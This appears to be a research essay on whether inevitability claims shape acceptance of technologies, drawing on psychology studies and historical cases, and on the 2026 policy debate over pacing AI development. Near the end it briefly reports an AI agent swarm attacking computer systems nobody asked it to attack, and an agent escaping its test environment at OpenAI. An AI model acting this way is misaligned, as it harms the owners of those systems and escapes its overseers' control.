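Psychologists have tested whether people come to like what they expect. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) gave a questionnaire to 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 presidential election. Each questionnaire opened with one of five forecasts from supposed experts, ranging from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when the forecast favoured him, and they rated Bush lower as his chances fell. Democrats also rated Gore lower as his chances fell, but the rise in their ratings of Bush as his chances improved fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

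In their other study, 203 Stanford students read that tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of rising or falling, by either a small or a very large amount. Students objected less to a very large rise when told it was more likely, and wanted a very large cut less when told it was unlikely. The odds made no difference to their views of small changes. People seem to adjust their wishes only when the outcome matters to them.

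People's beliefs only loosely followed the stated odds, so calling a change certain doesn't by itself convince them that it is. When Kay and colleagues asked a separate group how likely the change was, on a nine-point scale, the average answers were 4.26, 4.63 and 6.00 for stated chances of 20, 50 and 80 per cent. Students also found a fee cut much harder to believe than a rise.

The effect of calling a technology inevitable may depend on whether people believe it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told 76 undergraduates that, according to experts, lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the lower limits would definitely take effect, and a third read that they would take effect if officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students who thought the limits were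 certain liked them more, while those who thought they were only likely disliked them more. The effects came from students who drove a lot.

A larger study had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who thought a US ban was certain cared less about using a phone at the wheel. Those who thought it was only likely cared more, even when they read that officials were quite unlikely to vote against it. The Indian ban had neither effect, so participants weren't simply inferring that a ban nobody opposed must be a good idea.

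The two papers appear to conflict because Kay and colleagues found that people came to view outcomes more favorably even when those outcomes were only likely. One possible explanation is that a phone ban restricts what a person can do, while an election result doesn't. The difference could also be due to chance. The groups were small by current standards, and the two main results of the speed-limit study had p-values of .04 and .06, so a large replication might find weaker effects or none.

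Kristin Laurin went on to study real changes in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). In each of her three field studies, people already knew what was going to happen and when. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports how many people she surveyed:

| Change | Surveyed before | Surveyed after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco bans the sale of plastic water bottles | 29 | 50 others | More favourable views of the ban afterwards |
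| Ontario bans smoking in parks and on restaurant patios | 127 smokers | 121 other smokers | Those surveyed afterwards remembered smoking there less |
| Donald Trump becomes president | 621 | The same 621 | Nearly twice as many became more favourable as became less favourable |

All the smokers had described their habits before, so Laurin could compare each person's two answers. Only those she asked again after the ban gave a different account. The shift towards Trump happened within three days of the inauguration and included people who had wanted another president. The San Francisco result is the weakest of the three because it compared tiny groups with different people in each.

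Everybody knew the outcome beforehand, so greater certainty is unlikely to explain these shifts. Laurin suggests that a change feels real only once it is in force, and that people then look for ways to feel better about it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she infers that polls about a planned measure overestimate the opposition it will meet. If she is right, even a prediction that everyone believes does less to win people over than the event itself.

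People may instead come to support a change because it turns out better than they feared. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* predicted that New York drivers would think better of a charge for entering the busiest part of Manhattan once they were paying it. The charge began in January 2025, and polls in the following months found more support. But traffic was also moving faster, so New Yorkers may simply have liked the result.

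Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) conducted the largest study of timing, *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. They analysed surveys of 49,674 people about real measures, including workplace smoking bans in Europe and seat-belt laws in the United States, and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 people. The experiments asked people in Britain and Germany about measures such as compulsory vaccination and a tax on meat, according to IFLScience. Half gave their views of a future measure, and the other half were told it was already in force. People resisted future measures more than those in force. Explaining the benefits first reduced the resistance, according to the Technical University of Munich (2025).

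All this research concerns government rules and elections, which have fixed dates and legal force. We can only guess whether it applies to forecasts about technology, but the effect plausibly depends on how completely people believe the claim. People who are fully convinced may come to terms with the technology, while those who see even a small chance of stopping it may fight harder, and most technologies leave such a chance. Opponents are also probably strongest before a technology arrives, as when Congress voted on Boeing's airliner before anyone had built one.

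General Maxwell's prediction that people would come to accept the sonic boom was a similar guess, and the Oklahoma City test had already given him reason to doubt it. Pollsters interviewed residents three times during the five-month test, and the share who thought they could live with the booms fell from about 90 per cent to 73. The booms became stronger during the test, which may explain part of the fall, but there is little sign that residents were persuading themselves to like them.

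### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied whether participants read that a technology is inevitable. According to *Reactance and future narratives*, nobody had directly compared the effect of "this future will come" with that of "this future could come".

A few experiments come close to testing the effect of calling a technology inevitable. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three, with a total of 7,867 American adults. Their message closest to a claim of inevitability was that AI has already become a regular part of life, which is a claim about the present. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, and the good news reduced support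 for regulation. A 2020 experiment used a fatalistic article arguing that bias in algorithms is unavoidable, but that is a claim about a technology's faults, not its arrival.

A better experiment would describe the same unfamiliar technology to everyone, but tell some participants that it will come into wide use whatever people decide and others that its spread depends on voters. A technology that is bound to spread sounds popular and good, so the researchers would need to separate that impression from the feeling of having no choice. They could borrow the Indian comparison from Laurin and colleagues by telling half the participants that the technology is coming to another country.

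It would also have to measure what people do. An opponent who still hates the technology but no longer bothers to sign a petition is exactly what inevitability rhetoric is supposed to produce, and a question about attitudes would miss it. Suppose that 10 per cent of opponents would normally sign and that the claim reduces this to 7 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need

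n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350

opponents. That is more than Laurin and colleagues recruited for both of their studies, but an online survey could easily do it.

Testing for a self-fulfilling prophecy is harder because it depends on how people affect one another. Researchers could put participants in groups of ten and give each group a project that pays off only if at least six members put money into it. Half the groups would read a confident prediction that the project will go ahead. If more of those groups reached six contributors than the groups that read no prediction, the prediction would have helped the projects go ahead.

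### Race arguments and the money that followed

The argument that calling a technology inevitable kept failing projects alive assumes that officials believed the claim, that their belief changed a funding decision, and that the project would otherwise have ended sooner. The American supersonic airliner and nuclear-powered aircraft are the best tests of this argument because in both cases officials heard that a rival would have the technology first.

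Under this race argument, the technology is inevitable because the rival will build it regardless, but one's own country can still choose its share. This makes the argument much better for raising money than a pure inevitability claim, which gives people no reason to fund something that will happen anyway.

Magruder (1971), the director of the supersonic programme, warned Air Force supporters in New York on 23 February 1971, about a month before the final votes, that without the American aircraft the American aerospace industry in its present form "may not survive". He also described a European drive to sell aircraft in every part of the market, but he never claimed that the American aircraft was bound to come. However, one of the panels that reviewed the programme for Nixon in 1969 had found that the programme's effect on the industry was hard to assess but appeared small, because the military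 had already developed supersonic technology.

In 1963 American officials seem to have believed that someone would build supersonic airliners, and they were right. Primack and von Hippel compare their reasoning to the nuclear arms race. Britain and France had answered America's lead in long-distance jets by planning a faster aircraft, and the Americans felt obliged to plan one faster still. They feared for national prestige and the balance of payments as well as for the manufacturers. But Kennedy gave Congress three grounds for stopping the American programme, which would have made no sense if he had thought that programme was inevitable.

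Belief in a Soviet nuclear aircraft was less uniform. It was strong in the Air Force and among some members of Congress, but President Eisenhower publicly dismissed *Aviation Week*'s 1958 report.

The timing suggests that the belief that supersonic airliners were inevitable influenced American funding in 1963, when Pan American's Concorde options, the Johnson committee's recommendation and Kennedy's announcement came within weeks of each other. Its influence on Nixon's 1969 decision to continue the programme is much less clear. His reviewers had told him that the foreign threat was not materialising, but he still gave the reason Kennedy had given six years earlier, keeping the American lead.

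The American nuclear aircraft programme began in 1946 and the Soviet one in 1955, so a race with the Soviets can't explain why the American programme started. The alarm of 1958 is more likely to have had an effect, but no order for an aircraft followed, so at most it protected a research budget.

**Would the projects have ended sooner?** Without a foreign rival, Kennedy might never have started the supersonic programme, since the institute that supplied his market estimates had judged it uneconomic. If Nixon had taken his reviewers' advice, the programme would have ended about eighteen months earlier. But foreign competition wasn't the only reason for its support. Boeing had the contract, and Senator Magnuson could punish colleagues who voted against the programme. Magruder boasted that 24 congressional committees had studied and endorsed it, and some of their members were surely thinking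 about jobs.

The nuclear aircraft is a weaker case. The Air Force dropped its planned nuclear bomber in 1956, but the research continued until 1961. One explanation is fear of the Soviet Union. A more ordinary one, supported by the auditors' account of a programme without steady direction, is that nobody took responsibility for ending it until a new president arrived.

The evidence therefore supports only the modest claim that race arguments can prolong a project. They probably helped to start the supersonic airliner and may have extended it by up to eighteen months. They may also have extended the nuclear aircraft by about two years, though the evidence for that is thin. They did not secure either project, because they persuaded people who controlled public money but would not have to operate the aircraft. The airlines and the Defense Department, which would have operated them, never made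 a firm commitment.

### Who was really ahead

American scientists also argued for building the atomic bomb before a rival did. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that bombs of a new type might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. *Technology and Society* describes the letter as a warning that set off the race Einstein and Szilard feared.

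| American project | Feared rival | What the rival did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany | Never made a sustained effort | Used in 1945 |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Soviet Union | Flew a reactor that gave no thrust | Cancelled in 1961 |
| Supersonic airliner | Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Carried passengers | Cancelled in 1971 |

The United States built the atomic bomb although Germany had barely started on one, and it abandoned its supersonic airliner while its rivals were ahead. Whether a race argument is true evidently has little to do with whether the project survives. The consequences of coming second matter more. Losing to Germany might have meant losing the war, whereas Concorde took very little business from American manufacturers. Feasibility mattered as well. Roosevelt first responded to Einstein's 1939 letter by setting up a committee with a tiny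 budget, and the large sums came only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

### Excuses and selected cases

One objection to the historical argument is that sponsors may have chosen a project for other reasons and used the race to justify it. Nixon's decision fits this well. He still relied on the race argument after it had been refuted, so it was probably not his real reason. Magruder's speech is also poor evidence of what anyone believed, since it was his job to defend the programme.

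The order of events in 1963 suggests the opposite. The Johnson committee was taking the Anglo-French project very seriously before Kennedy had decided anything, particularly after Pan American's announcement. Even an excuse can affect a decision, though. A senator who wanted Boeing subcontracts for his state needed a reason he could give in public, and national leadership was a more acceptable one. To distinguish what officials believed from what they found convenient to say, historians would need private papers written before each decision.

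The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that these cases were chosen because the technologies stopped. Calling them inevitable therefore failed in every case, even if such claims usually help a technology succeed. The atomic bomb, for example, was built after its supporters argued that a rival might build one first. The World Wide Web is a milder example, since its promoters in the 1990s also called it unstoppable. But the Web was cheap and useful, so it would probably have spread without them.

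A fair test would start with predictions instead of outcomes. A historian could list every new technology that one trade magazine discussed in 1960, record which ones its writers called inevitable, and track how much money each one received afterward. The historian would need to compare the technologies called inevitable with others that engineers of the time thought about equally promising, because writers tend to call a technology inevitable when it already looks likely to succeed.

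## How the cases are used in the argument over slowing AI

Maas and AI Impacts collected cases of abandoned technologies mainly to find out whether anyone could slow or stop AI, a question people had been arguing about since at least 2000.

### From relinquishment to pacing

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots would give small groups, or the machines themselves, destructive power that had previously required a state and rare materials. He didn't believe anyone could build a shield against these technologies. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote (quoted in Verfassungsblog), by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous.

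Joy's precedents included biological weapons, which President Nixon gave up in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union later signed the treaty banning them but secretly expanded its programme. American officials publicly voiced suspicions in 1980, but the United States did not restart its own programme, so a rival's cheating doesn't always restart a race. However, the United States lost little by abstaining, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

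Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, returned to the question in December 2022 with an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She thought that many people who feared an AI catastrophe had dismissed slowing AI too quickly. She listed technologies that people had held back despite strong incentives, among them human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering, and she questioned whether AI is an arms race at all. A country in an ordinary race loses by holding back. If the technology might kill the winner along with everyone else, the right choice depends on the numbers. Let L be the loss from coming second, D the harm of a catastrophe, and d the amount by which one country's restraint lowers the chance of it. Holding back is better when

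d × D > L

If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as coming second, restraint is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who expects rivals to build the same system anyway will think restraint barely lowers that chance and will keep racing.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but none did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the companies would have had no good use for the time. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying for the dangers of later ones, and compared doing so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that current models could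 teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) disputes the usual argument that human-level AI is too useful not to build, and that if one company refuses, a less responsible one will do it. Lovely quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". He also quotes the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and whose manifesto describes progress as an engine that "cannot be stopped". He counters with the biologists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms) in the 1970s, and the absence of cloned children.

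Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but he makes his case without abandoned technologies. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes which uses make money.

### What follows from the cases

Germany's closure of working nuclear reactors refutes the claim that no valuable technology is ever stopped. The cases also include confident predictions of inevitability that proved wrong, which is a reason to trust today's predictions somewhat less.

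The fact that some valuable technologies were stopped does not show that AI can be. The cases are evidence about AI only if it shares the features that made those technologies stop. They also cannot show how likely a technology is to be stopped, because people selected cases in which the technology was stopped.

Lovely's examples support different conclusions. Human cloning is weak evidence that people can refuse a tempting technology, since nobody has shown that it would work. The recombinant DNA moratorium is good evidence that scientists can pause research. It began in 1974, safety guidelines replaced it in 1976, and a large biotechnology industry followed. It is little evidence that a technology can be stopped for good, but most of the 2026 proposals for AI are only for a delay.

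However, the delay might have to be nearly complete. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

### Profits and the number of developers

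AI differs most clearly from the five technologies in that its intermediate products are profitable. The nuclear bomber earned nothing in fifteen years, whereas AI companies sell each model while they train the next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Congress ended Boeing's airliner by withholding a subsidy, but it could not end these companies' work that way.

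One reply is that AI companies could afford to slow down because they would still profit from their existing models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that spends 64 per cent of its computing power on research into more capable models and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under the paper's proposed limit, research would fall to 19 per cent and serving customers would rise to 51 per cent, so the company could sell more use of the models it already has. This works only if its competitors obey the same limit, since customers would otherwise move to a company with a better model.

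The number of developers is another obstacle, because Maas associated restraint with technologies that one institution firmly owned. The United States alone has at least five companies developing leading models. Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

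Those who think AI can be slowed reply that AI developers depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. That gives a few governments something close to the power to slow AI. But the American government has used its control over chips mainly to hold back China. Chips already in data centres would also keep working if governments cut off new supplies.

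### Rivals and substitutes

Rivalry between states did little to save the supersonic airliner, because the United States lost very little by coming second. Most governments think they would lose far more by coming second in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

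Lifland, Halstead and colleagues answer in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow China too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and an American slowdown would leave them less to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese companies depend on copying, but it would stop being true if they took the lead, which a long American slowdown would make more likely. Lifland and his colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and they would like domestic limits to lead to an international agreement.

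The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei less about China than about how long it will take to make AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. A treaty is less necessary if, as Amodei thinks, a year or two might be enough.

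Ballistic missiles replaced the nuclear-powered bomber, but no comparable substitute exists for general-purpose AI, which is itself a substitute for many kinds of human work. Programs built for one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the medical benefits without the general abilities that worry people. Advocates of slowing AI can also say that a limit on future models would leave people the models they already use. That weakens the comparison with Concorde, whose passengers lost the whole service, but existing models would not satisfy an army or a company that wants an advantage over its rivals.

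### Thresholds that people can measure

Large data centres are easy to find because the biggest use as much electricity as a city, but it is harder to establish what happens inside them. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant under construction soon becomes obvious, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Monitors had a similar problem with peaceful nuclear explosions, because they could detect a blast but not its purpose. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access that employees have.

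OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold based on the models themselves. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he wants the industry to limit AI development using a shared measure called perplexity. It describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words, or pieces of words, in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word or piece that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8.

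A limit on perplexity would resemble the FAA's 1973 rule, which used speed as a stand-in for noise. But perplexity tracks danger less closely than speed tracks noise. Companies train their models further after the text-prediction stage, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they can do. The score also depends on the test passage, and a company could improve it by training on that passage. Still, the FAA's crude rule has lasted for decades, which suggests that an inexact measure can be useful if the law requires it and officials can check it.

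### Public aversion

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Hundreds of millions of people nevertheless use it every week. Congress, by contrast, cancelled Boeing's supersonic airliner before it entered service, so voters did not lose anything they were already using.

Many people who build AI are also concerned. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing development. They did not ask their employers to stop, and explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

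The scientists most able to do cloning avoided it. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering research would work for AI, because so many people have already invested their careers in AI. A norm against breaking safety rules seems more achievable, but governments would first have to write the rules.

Accidents helped turn Italy and Germany against nuclear power, and a serious AI accident happened in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cites it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. So far the incident has led to voluntary promises.

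### What companies and governments did in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on safety. Basu describes it as self-regulation, with outside evaluators, independent board oversight and a vague reference to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but called the pact only "a start". Karpf objects to leaving safety to the companies, since the company whose chief executive is calling for a slower pace is winning the race.

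Competitors that slow down together also risk breaking the law, because antitrust rules forbid companies to agree to restrict output. Amodei had acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. This problem hardly arose in the five historical cases, because governments made the main decisions.

Anthropic acted alone on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of the files that contain it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more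 than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects including alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to research more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far beyond human ability.

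| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
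| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods gain less time than one might hope because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The pretraining delay gains even less because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in force throughout AI's rapid improvement. Lifland's results roughly agree with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model.

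Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading companies are a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely changing when anyone reaches dangerous capabilities. By the usual test, Anthropic's measure counts as a delay rather than restraint, because the company expects to start training in January.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September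 after an agent escaped its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The proposal does not name the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Officials overrode Kennedy's written limits for the supersonic airliner even though those were far more specific.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee the same day that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the compact's main elements as human intervention, incident reporting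 and independent safety checks.

The main obstacle is the United States. Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House announced a smaller step that month, a hotline with China, the other leading AI power, for reporting AI incidents. The compact's wording will matter too. In 2005 the UN adopted a declaration against human cloning that each government could interpret in its own way, and governments could do the same with "humans must always retain control" unless the compact defines control.
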